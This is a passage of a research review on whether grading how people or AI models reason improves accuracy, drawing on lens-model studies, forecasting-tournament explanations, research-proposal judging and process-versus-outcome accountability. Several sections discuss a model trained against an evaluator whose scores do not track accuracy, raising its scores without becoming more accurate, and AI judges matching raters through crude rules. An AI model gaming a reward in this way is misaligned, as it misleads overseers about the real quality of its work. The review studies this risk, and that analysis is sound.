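The first product is the accuracy a judge gets by following a simple rule, and it can never exceed Re, however good the judge. Larrick and Feiler give the extreme case of a fair coin, where nobody can become an expert because there is nothing to learn. The second product is the accuracy a judge gets by departing from the rule. Rich reasoning has to improve accuracy mostly through this product, because patterns among the cues, unusual facts and hunches all appear in the equation as departures.

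Rs is slightly misleading because a tired judge and a judge who applies a subtle rule perfectly every time will both stray from a weighted sum, and so have a low Rs. Only C distinguishes them, since a valid subtle rule raises C and tiredness does not.

Suppose Re is 0.7 and G is 0.9, so the cues are fairly informative and the judges have nearly the right priorities. A simple judge follows the rule closely, with an Rs of 0.95, and adds nothing to it:

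0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.60.

A richer judge has the same priorities but takes each case on its own terms. This brings Rs down to 0.6. In return, the judge picks up a little valid information that the formula misses, and C is 0.1:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.71 × 0.8 = 0.38 + 0.06 = 0.44.

The richer judge's extra knowledge adds 0.06 to its accuracy, but its loss of consistency lowers accuracy by 0.22. It would need a C of about 0.39 to match the simple judge. The table repeats the calculation for smaller losses of consistency.

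| Rs of the richer judge | Accuracy if C is 0 | C needed to match the simple judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

These thresholds depend on how much a weighted sum can explain. If Re were only 0.2, the simple judge would score 0.17, and the judge with an Rs of 0.6 would need a C of just 0.08 to match that. A judge who departs from a formula loses little accuracy when the formula predicts almost nothing, but also gains none if what the formula misses is random.

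### How much judges add in practice

The averages below come from the 2007 version of Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis, which collected lens model results from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The published article, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), uses a somewhat different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers. The last row multiplies G by Re to estimate how accurate the judges would have been if they had always followed their own rules.

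| | All tasks | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Re (predictability) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Rs (consistency) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| G (match of weights) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| C (what the judge adds) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Judges' rules, applied perfectly | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

An average C of 0.05 is far too small to make up for the accuracy lost when Rs is 0.80. The true average may be somewhat higher, because Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero when a paper gave no figure for C. They thought this reasonable given how experimenters had generated the data. In every group of tasks they examined, the judges' rules would on average have been more accurate than the judges.

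The experts' C was 0.17, so their departures from a simple rule contained real information, some of it perhaps from facts that the researchers had left out of the list of cues. They were also at least as consistent as the novices, so the erratic judge in the worked example does not represent the average expert. But the weights they gave the cues matched the correct weights less well than the novices' did, and their tasks were a little less predictable. Their accuracy was 0.49, almost exactly what their own rules would have scored. Expertise made no significant difference to accuracy, either in the raw averages or after Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for Re and C. Ruscio (2000) describes the same pattern in clinical work, where substantial bodies of research had found that neither training nor experience affected the quality of judgments.

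Having more cues didn't help either. Judges with two cues averaged 0.63, while those with more than three averaged 0.51. Judges were about as consistent in the larger tasks, but G was 0.71, compared with 0.88 in the smaller ones. People seem to have trouble weighting facts properly when they have many of them. Within the larger tasks, judges who had to find or assess the cues themselves did much better than those who were given them ready-made (0.62 against 0.46). This fits Dawes's view that experts are better at picking out information than at combining it.

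These comparisons are rough because the tasks differed in many ways and only 27 of them involved experts. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews of this literature failed to correct properly for measurement error and other artefacts of study design, which may have distorted such comparisons. The table is probably better evidence that C tends to be small than that any groups differ by a few hundredths.

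### Broken legs, real and imagined

In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema. Someone who knows that the man has broken his leg is plainly right to depart from the formula, but such facts rarely turn up.

Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right. Ten of its 200 mistakes involve something like a broken leg. An expert who overrules the formula only in those ten cases gets 810 right. But suppose the expert also overrules it in 100 ordinary cases that seem exceptional. The formula was right in about 80 of these, so the expert loses about 80 correct predictions, gains about 20 and ends up with about 750.

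On a yes-or-no question, an expert who overrules a formula improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong more than half the time in the cases the expert picks out. If a fact doubles the formula's error rate from 20% to 40%, the formula's prediction is still more likely to be right than the opposite one, so the fact justifies only less confidence in it. An expert can therefore cite a fact that is true, relevant and missing from the formula, and still be wrong to overrule the formula because of it.

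People find too many broken legs partly because every case has details that could seem to justify an exception. They also seldom learn which of their exceptions were mistakes. Larrick and Feiler point out that managers see how the people they hire perform but not how the people they reject would have performed. A manager who turns down a strong applicant because of something odd in the interview will probably never learn that it was irrelevant.

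Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that some physicians can tell when a case fits no familiar pattern and they need to search deliberately for the diagnosis. Klein regards this ability to notice anomalies as a mark of real expertise. But noticing that a case is unusual is a different skill from knowing how far to adjust the prediction, and Kahneman and Klein think people are poor at distinguishing their own correct intuitions from faulty ones. An evaluator who gives marks for attention to the details of a case rewards the ability to notice what is unusual about it.

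### Detail makes a story convincing and less probable

The probability that two things are both true can't be greater than the probability that either one is true:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) how easily people mistake a more detailed statement for a more probable one. They described a woman named Linda as single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had been deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice. In one version of the experiment, 85% of people thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The feminism fits the description and makes the longer statement a better story, but the longer statement can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

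Professionals made a similar mistake when forecasting. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its scenario was only one way the first could happen. The invasion supplied a cause for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

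Critics such as Gerd Gigerenzer have objected that people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and people do make the mistake less often when asked how many out of 100 such women are bank tellers. This may well mean that ordinary people aren't being irrational, but it is less help to someone designing a reward for reasoning, because an evaluator who rates how sound an argument seems is rating its plausibility.

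The same arithmetic applies to a rationale. Suppose a forecaster expects a government to fall because the finance minister will resign, the coalition will then split, and the prime minister will lose a confidence vote. If each step has an 80% chance once the one before has happened, the whole account has a probability of 0.8³, or about 0.51. Two more such steps reduce it to about 0.33. The government might also fall in other ways, so its fall is more probable than any one account of it. A careful forecaster can write a detailed scenario and still give a sensible probability for the event, but the forecast suffers if the scenario's vividness leads them to raise that probability.

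Added detail can make a conclusion more or less probable. Three independent pieces of evidence that a minister has already resigned make the resignation more probable, while adding three events that must all happen makes a scenario less probable. Both make the reasoning longer and more specific, so they can look alike. Kahneman and Klein say that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, and much less on its quality. Weak evidence that repeats itself can therefore make people very confident.

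### When giving reasons makes judgment worse

Making people stop and examine their reasons can make their judgements worse, as Wilson and Schooler (1991) found in two situations in *Thinking too much*. In the first, 49 college students rated several brands of strawberry jam, and Wilson and Schooler compared their ratings with those of trained experts. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* gives the correlations with the experts' ranking as 0.55 for the students who had written about their choice of subject and 0.11 for those who had analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams.

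In the second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler explain the first effect by suggesting that analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, which people then act on. In the lens model, this would lower G. They explain the second by suggesting that working through many attributes can make the options look more alike, so that people discriminate less between them. This second effect is relevant to any reward for covering a long list of considerations.

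There are several reasons to be cautious about the jam study. The MIT Press Reader notes that most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have relied on confused memories. In an early version, five students gave their reasons for each jam straight after tasting it and agreed better with the experts, but five is too few to settle anything. The students may also have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they had just written. Agreement with professional tasters is also a weak form of accuracy, because no later event proves a ranking of jams right or wrong. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that changing an attitude after analysing reasons is not in itself harmful, and that the new attitude might even be better informed.

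The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made a bolder claim, that people make better complex choices when a distraction leaves the decision to unconscious thought. In an early experiment, 60% of distracted people chose the best of four cars, against 25% of those who had deliberated. Many researchers could not reproduce this, and according to The MIT Press Reader, a study of almost 400 people found that about 60% chose the best option regardless of how they made the choice. These failures do not refute Wilson and Schooler, who claimed only that stating reasons sometimes distorts a judgment, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on a single jam experiment with 49 students. The same caution applies to *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, in which Nordgren and Dijksterhuis conclude that thinking too much makes people's preferences less consistent. If they are right, deliberation can also lower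 Rs.

### Two conditions for trusting an expert

Kahneman documented errors of intuition for much of his career, while Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and others whose intuitions were remarkably good. They set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition. They thought it required a regular environment, with stable relations between the cues a person can observe and what happens next. The expert also needed an adequate opportunity to learn those relations through long practice and rapid, clear feedback.

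A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players sometimes lose good bets, but they can learn to recognise which bets are good. Kahneman and Klein argue that long-range political forecasting lacks this regularity. If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, they say, twentieth-century history would have been very different, but nobody could say how. If they are right, a more elaborate theory of politics can't make such forecasts much better.

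Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment "wicked" when people learn the wrong lessons from it. One of his examples, borrowed from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century doctor known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so his hunches kept coming true because he was infecting them.

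Karelaia and Hogarth's data complicate the second condition. They compared experiments in which people learned the right answer after each case, received information about their own decision rule, or learned how the cues related to the truth. Only the last kind of feedback had a detectable benefit after they adjusted for differences between the experiments, such as how well people performed at the start. Feedback about people's own process did no better than feedback about outcomes. But the experiments averaged only about 100 practice cases, far fewer than a weather forecaster gets over years of work.

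Neither condition concerns how an expert reasons. To judge whether someone's prediction is likely to be accurate, Kahneman and Klein recommend looking at the environment and the person's history of learning it, and they warn against relying on the person's confidence. An employer could apply both tests without hearing the person explain their reasoning. The tests have to be applied to each task separately, because people are often skilled at one part of their job and not at another. A financial analyst may be good at estimating how well a company will do but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

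### Which of these mechanisms could affect a language model

The environment limits how accurate any judge can be. If the available evidence does not settle whether a government will fall, a model cannot remove that uncertainty by reasoning about the same evidence at greater length. It could do better by finding new evidence.

For mathematics, the equation implies nearly the opposite. The question determines the answer, so luck plays no part, but no weighted sum of a problem's surface features comes close to predicting it. Re is therefore near zero, and almost all of a solver's accuracy has to come through C, which can be very high. Long, elaborate reasoning should improve accuracy in such a subject, as it did when a model's second check of its geometry caught a sign error. The findings on clinicians and admissions officers are a poor guide to subjects like mathematics because they come from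 tasks where a simple sum of cues already captures much of what anyone can know.

Models do not get tired or bored, but their answers can still vary because they usually draw tokens at random. The same question can therefore lead to different traces and different answers. Developers can reduce this variation by averaging over many attempts, much as averaging the judgments of 29 psychologists removed most of the noise from Goldberg's data. Averaging does not remove an error that all the attempts share, such as giving too much weight to the same striking detail.

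The broken-leg problem could well carry over to AI models. A model can search a long case file for particulars faster than any clinician, and a reward for citing them would encourage it to treat more cases as exceptions. The jam experiment applies less directly. Its result may be explained by people having to remember a fading taste, but a model can reread the question. However, a model uses its reasoning trace as input, so a plausible but irrelevant reason in the trace can influence everything that follows. The conjunction effect could make the model overconfident in its own scenario and lead whoever marks the reasoning to prefer a more detailed one.

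Training can give a model far more practice than any human expert gets, with an immediate score for every attempt. When a program checks the answers, this practice satisfies both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. An outcome-blind evaluator can score attempts just as promptly and consistently, and a model can learn to predict those scores very well. But if the scores don't track accuracy, the model is in a wicked environment, and more practice will improve its scores but not necessarily its accuracy.

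## Whether people and AI judges can tell accurate reasoning from impressive reasoning

Forecasting tournaments can directly test whether an evaluator's marks track accuracy. Forecasters write down a probability and their reasons, and weeks or months later the event has either happened or not. IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, sponsored a large tournament from 2011 to 2015 with questions on world politics, economics and security. Karvetski and colleagues analysed forecasts from the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They took each forecaster's first explanation for each yes-or-no question and dropped any under ten words, which left 55,463 forecasts with explanations.

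Most of the explanations are brief, with a median length of 35 words. In December 2013, for example, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before the new year. They explained that time was running out, that the United States still wanted to discuss nuclear weapons, and that Kim had not signalled any willingness to do so.

### Sixty markers and one score

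Karvetski and colleagues described sixty patterns of reasoning, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, and recorded in advance how they expected each to relate to accuracy. They expected "statistical reasoning", which means using past cases or data, such as how often similar events have happened, to go with better forecasts. They expected "simplification bias", which means reducing a complex situation to a simplistic one, to go with worse forecasts. Other markers cover reliance on gut feeling, attention to the deadline, and statements that something is nearly certain.

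OpenAI's GPT-4o read each explanation together with the question and the forecaster's probability. It scored every marker 0 if the pattern was absent, 1 if the evidence was partial or mixed, and 2 if it was clearly present. Scoring the whole collection cost about $400.

Karvetski and colleagues started with 60 markers, dropped ten that almost never appeared, and combined the rest into one composite score for each explanation. They weighted the markers using LASSO, a form of regression that chooses weights to predict a target (here, accuracy) and sets a weight to zero if its marker adds too little. They tested the weights on explanations that had not been used to fit them, so the composite could not succeed by memorising particular cases. In the model for single forecasts, 19 of the 50 markers received a nonzero weight. The largest positive weight went to explanations that fitted the probability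 given, and the largest negative weight to extreme confidence.

Some questions are easier than others, so the study compared each forecast with the median of the 11 previous forecasts on the same question. It subtracted the forecaster's Brier score from the median's. If the median is 30%, a forecaster says 10% and the event doesn't happen, the forecaster gains 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. If the event happens, the result is 0.49 − 0.81 = −0.32.

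The composite's correlation with this measure was 0.19, compared with 0.06 for older methods of text analysis, which mostly count words of various kinds and estimate how complex the writing is.

### Why the correlation is higher for people than for forecasts

Karvetski and colleagues also calculated season-long scores for forecasters who had explained their forecasts on at least ten questions. They compared each person's Brier score with everyone else's on each question, then averaged the results. A composite fitted to this measure correlated with it at 0.51, compared with 0.39 for the older methods. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the composite accounts for about 4% of the differences between single forecasts and 26% of the differences between forecasters.

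Luck explains much of the gap. Even an ideal forecast sometimes gets a bad Brier score, and readers can't tell from the explanations which forecasts will. Over many questions, luck largely cancels out, while differences in skill remain.

As an invented example, suppose skill accounts for 5% of the variation in single scores and luck for 95%. Even a perfect measure of skill would then correlate with single scores at only √0.05, or about 0.22. Averaging 30 forecasts for each person leaves the variation from skill at 5 but divides the variation from luck by 30, to about 3.2. Skill then accounts for 61% of the remaining variation, and the perfect measure's correlation rises to √0.61, or about 0.78. The example shows why 0.19 is a better result than it looks, and how the composite can reach 0.51 without being any better at judging a single explanation.

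The single-forecast measure also counts only a person's first forecast on a question, while the season score covers the whole time the question is open and so rewards people who keep revising. People who write careful explanations may also revise more, in which case part of the 0.51 reflects diligence.

A track record was more informative than either. Among people who took part in consecutive seasons, accuracy in one season correlated with accuracy in the next at 0.70 on average, compared with 0.55 for the composite. For single forecasts, the composite did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16 compared with 0.13 for past accuracy. Someone hiring forecasters would therefore learn more from their past results than from their reasons, and would need the reasons mainly for newcomers.

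### What human readers reward

In a separate experiment during the tournament's last season, other forecasters who had already forecast the same questions rated some of the explanations from 1 to 5. They judged how useful each explanation was and how well it applied a checklist that the project taught, which included comparing the question with similar past cases and identifying the key players and their incentives. For the 5,190 explanations with at least three ratings, Karvetski and colleagues compared the average rating with a composite whose weights came only from earlier seasons.

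The correlation between the average rating and the accuracy of a single forecast was 0.07, which accounts for half of 1% of the variation. For the composite, measured on the same texts, it was 0.23. The correlations with each forecaster's overall accuracy were higher, at 0.40 for the ratings and 0.50 for the composite, but that comparison covered only 141 people and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.097). Among all 409 people with at least one rated explanation, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.42, a larger difference that was very unlikely to be due to chance.

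Raters tended to give longer explanations higher ratings, but the longer explanations did not come with more accurate forecasts. The square root of an explanation's word count correlated at 0.62 with its average rating and at −0.03 with the accuracy of the forecast. (The square root gives each extra word less weight as explanations get longer.)

The raters tended to give higher ratings to explanations with concrete facts and attention to timing, which went with accuracy, and lower ratings to those with gut feeling and oversimplification, which went with inaccuracy. But they misjudged how much each feature mattered. Karvetski and colleagues used the markers and length to predict ratings in one regression and accuracy in another, and the two sets of weights were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. Length had the largest weight in predicting ratings but a slightly negative one in predicting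 accuracy. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast but barely affected the ratings. In terms of the lens model, the raters had a low G because they weighted relevant cues badly.

The raters also disagreed with each other, and the average correlation between the ratings of two people who had rated at least 100 of the same explanations was only 0.33. Averaging several ratings removes some of this noise, but it does not remove a preference, shared by most of the raters, for longer explanations.

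The comparison was somewhat unfair to the raters, who saw the explanation without the probability, whereas GPT-4o received both. The marker with the largest positive weight was whether the reasons support the forecast, which nobody can judge without knowing the forecast. The raters could still have penalised overconfident wording, since the description of the overconfidence marker mentions claims that something "will" or "will not" happen.

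GPT-4o's scores might also have reflected outcomes in its training data, which ran to October 2023. That data may well have included the fact that the talks with North Korea did not resume, which could have raised the explanation's score. Karvetski and colleagues checked for this with 42,809 explanations from a later study of forecasting teams, whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025. They applied the weights from the tournament without refitting them, and the correlations were only a little lower than before, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the result.

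| Correlation with accuracy | Composite | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Tournament, forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Later study, single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Later study, forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

In the later study, human readers were slightly better than the composite at judging single forecasts. They rated how helpful each explanation was for updating their own forecasts, which may have led them to look for information they didn't have, whereas the checklist used by the tournament's raters may have led them to reward displays of technique. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also differed in their questions, participants and form of forecasts. The readers' result does rule out the simple conclusion that people can't judge reasoning. But even these readers favoured longer explanations, and length correlated with their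 ratings (0.53) more strongly than any of the markers did.

### Bad reasoning is easier to spot than the best reasoning

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the tournament's forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Forecasts in the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average, and those in the third-lowest by 0.04, an improvement of 0.09 across the bottom third. Accuracy improved by only 0.01 across the middle third and 0.02 across the top third. The pattern was similar for forecasters, though their accuracy rose more towards the top than it did for individual forecasts.

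Among the lowest-rated third of explanations in the tournament, higher human ratings went with more accurate forecasts, but there was no detectable relationship in the middle or top third. Reading an explanation may be enough to reject a forecast based on a hunch, but it helps much less in choosing between two competent arguments.

The scores were also weak when the researchers used them to select forecasts. They took the first 30 forecasts on each question, kept the 10 or 20 with the best-scoring explanations, and combined those into a group forecast. The result was little better than the median of all 30, probably because a median is already barely affected by most of the wild forecasts that the scores would have removed. Selecting forecasts by the forecasters' past accuracy, or by their average reasoning over a season, worked better.

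A reward with this shape would largely stop helping an AI system once most of its attempts looked competent, but training would keep pushing the system towards higher scores.

### Who decides what each marker is worth

The premise concerns an evaluator that doesn't know the outcomes, which is only partly true of the composite. GPT-4o gave its marks without being told how the events turned out, but tens of thousands of known outcomes determined how much each mark counted. Similarly, in Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded the features of each biopsy and a regression combined them. Karvetski and colleagues have good evidence that explanations contain information about accuracy, but less evidence that an evaluator could extract it without any known outcomes to learn from.

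Someone who writes a rubric without outcome data has to guess the weights. But the study's researchers mostly predicted the direction of each marker correctly. Of the 23 markers that clearly correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 went the way they expected, as did 34 of 36 for forecasters' overall accuracy. Dawes found that equal weights often predict well as long as each cue counts in the right direction, so adding up the marks without fitting any weights might also work fairly well.

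The human raters knew the checklist and mostly favoured the right features, yet they reached only 0.07 in the tournament, which is a reason for caution. Part of the problem was that length influenced their general impressions, although it was not on the checklist. Marking specific criteria separately should limit that influence, unless length also sways the judge's marks on each criterion.

AI judges applied the markers fairly consistently. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 82% of the time on whether a marker was present, and composites built from either model's marks predicted accuracy about equally well. Small changes to GPT-4o's instructions left between 82% and 95% of its marks unchanged, but asking it about one marker at a time left only 60% unchanged. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that seeing related markers together helps a model tell them apart. If so, how an AI judge marks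 a criterion such as "confirmation bias" depends partly on what else is on the list, and adding a line to a rubric could change the marks for existing lines.

### Which research proposal is better?

Many tasks, unlike tournament questions, have no date when the answer becomes known. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, each describing a research problem. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each set. They had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, an average of six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

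Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, a researcher who felt strongly confident agreed with researchers outside their discussion pair 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues built their test from these confident judgments, using only the 92 pairs of proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on 77% of these unusually clear cases. Without this filtering, an overseer who relied on one researcher's judgment would be rewarding proposals almost at random.

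Recordings of the discussions help explain why experts disagree so much. About 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, which rereading it can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and experiments could in principle settle many of those. A further 21% arose because the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which no experiment would settle.

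The best AI model in the August 2026 paper, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time. It needed a lot of reasoning to reach that score, and got only 48% when set to low effort. The other models scored so close to 50% that they could have been guessing, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score was uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

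Some of the errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Models also focused too much on how directly a proposal answered its prompt, although the rubric told them not to. This consideration drove 42% of their written justifications when both proposals answered the same prompt, against 5% when the prompts differed. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy on the same-prompt pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%, not far below the researchers. AI reviewers of finished papers seem to have a different bias. According to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), they focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviewers.

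Showing models examples of the researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others. Baig and colleagues read the models' justifications and found that the models often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. A judge that learns such rules may agree with the researchers more often without getting better at judging research.

These scores don't measure whether a model can pick research that will succeed, because nobody carried out the proposals. A model that disagrees with the researchers could be a worse judge than they are, or occasionally a better one. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can anticipate the ideas researchers go on to publish, similarly warns that matching a community's choices does not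 by itself imply better research.

Another way to test research judgment is to have people and models choose experiments and see how well they do. In *TasteVal* (2026), human experts designed experiments and interpreted the results without AI help, while the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 did the coding. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they began. At least two experts attempted each task with the same time limit and computing budget, and the best attempt became the human standard for judging AI models. A model could do badly on *TASTE* and still do well on this test, because *TASTE* only measures how well it predicts which written proposals researchers will prefer.

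### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out ideas from an earlier study. In that study, expert reviewers had rated written proposals for new ways of prompting language models, some from human researchers and some from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and then wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the papers and the code without knowing whether an idea had come from a person or from the model.

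The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. The last column gives the correlation between ideas' ratings before and after the experiments.

| | Before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI ideas (24)** | | | |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |
| **Human ideas (19)** | | | |
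| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |

When reviewers judged only the written ideas, the AI ideas scored higher on all four ratings. After the experiments, they scored lower on all four, although with so few projects those final differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell much more, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Reviewers who had to choose from the written ideas would have preferred the AI ones but would not have ended up with better projects.

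The correlations matter more for a reward, because a reward has to distinguish one idea from another. Reviewers predicted how effective each method would be before the experiments, and different reviewers rated its effectiveness against existing methods afterwards. The two ratings were nearly unrelated for the human ideas and only weakly related for the AI ones. Samples of 24 and 19 are too small to estimate these correlations precisely, and a moderate relationship could easily produce a figure like 0.17. Disagreement between the two sets of reviewers would also lower the correlations. The later ratings are still opinions, though those reviewers could see the results.

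The written reviews suggest what went wrong. Reviewers who saw only the idea often assumed that it would work. One wrote that a paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Reviewers who saw the results could judge how well the method had performed, and they noticed problems that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, including missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements. One reviewer was excited by a plan to have native speakers of several languages evaluate a model's output. The researcher who ran the project used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer marked the project down for lacking human evaluation.

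Six of the AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, and none of the human ideas did. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions. The AI seems to have been better at proposing impressive work than at planning work that someone could do in three months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may well have better ideas. Reviewers would still find proposals hard to judge, because a proposal describes what its author hopes to find.

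Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past projects to predict which new ideas will work. Its scores could then serve as a reward for generating ideas, without anyone spending 100 hours on each one. The model would learn from outcomes which features predict success, much as the composite learned its weights from resolved forecasts.

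## What happens when people are rewarded for how they reason

The features of people's explanations that predict accuracy might stop predicting it once people are rewarded for displaying them. The third premise is that they will still predict it. Psychologists tested a version of this premise on people long before developers tried it on AI systems. They told some participants that an evaluator would judge how they reached their decisions, and others that only their results would count.

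Psychologists use *accountability* to mean the expectation of having to answer to someone. Under *process accountability*, people answer only for how they thought, and under *outcome accountability*, only for the result. Process and outcome supervision in AI training are similar, but people who answer only for their process presumably still want to be right, whereas a model has no such motive unless earlier training gave it one.

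### The laboratory case for grading the process

By the end of the 1990s, experiments seemed to favour process accountability, which means making people answer for how they reach a decision rather than for its outcome. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews this work, including an influential 1999 survey by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock. In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people gave better-calibrated probabilities under process accountability than under outcome accountability. Other experimenters found that process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly and put less money into failing projects. The usual explanation was that outcome accountability, which Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, makes people anxious without telling them how to do better.

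These benefits may have depended on people not knowing what the evaluator wanted. Patil and colleagues point out that most of the experimenters deliberately kept participants unaware of what counted as a good process. People who don't know an evaluator's views have to prepare for any objection, which encourages balanced and self-critical thinking, while those who do know can just conform. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said accountability helps when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they are under no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

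That is hard to reproduce when training an AI system. The model is scored on thousands of attempts under the same rubric, so training steadily adapts it to the evaluator's preferences even if it never sees the rubric.

The experiments had other limits. Patil and colleagues suspect that many experimenters treated the process group more respectfully, inviting them to an interview about their thinking while often offering the outcome group only a cash bonus for good answers. Most of the tasks were also short and stable, and the experimenters knew the right answer and a good method for reaching it. People had little chance to learn from their mistakes, which is the main thing outcome accountability might encourage.

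Some of the findings have also held up poorly. The result about throwing good money after bad came from a 1992 experiment. Researchers later repeated it twice, the second time with a larger sample and a stronger form of accountability, and found no effect of either kind.

*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports an experiment in which 144 people estimated how poisonous invented bugs were, from 0 to 50, using features such as leg and wing length. Everyone made 250 practice judgments and saw the right answer after each. One group also had to explain 20 of these judgments, chosen at random, well enough for another person to reproduce them. Better explanations raised their chance of winning a €50 voucher.

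When everyone then judged new bugs, the typical error was 6.2 points for the people who had explained their judgments and 5.5 for those who had not. The statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that explaining made no difference. A second experiment, with 110 people and a simpler rule for toxicity, gave errors of 6.2 and 5.8. Explaining a judgment lowered people's confidence in it but did not make them more accurate. People explained each judgment after making it, so the explanation could have improved the judgment only if knowing they might have to explain it made them think harder.

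The benefit of holding people accountable for how they reach a judgment, rather than for its outcome, may depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability on simple tasks where each cue counts separately. There was no such advantage on configural tasks, where cues interact.

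Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments and found a similar pattern. Process and outcome accountability led to about equal performance overall, but process accountability was ahead by 0.96 standard deviations on simple tasks and outcome accountability by 0.48 on complex ones. The direction is plausible, but the numbers are unreliable because only three of the experiments used simple tasks and results varied widely even among tasks of similar complexity. The list of studies also gives the same group sizes for two unrelated experiments, apparently by mistake.

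### A ten-month forecasting experiment

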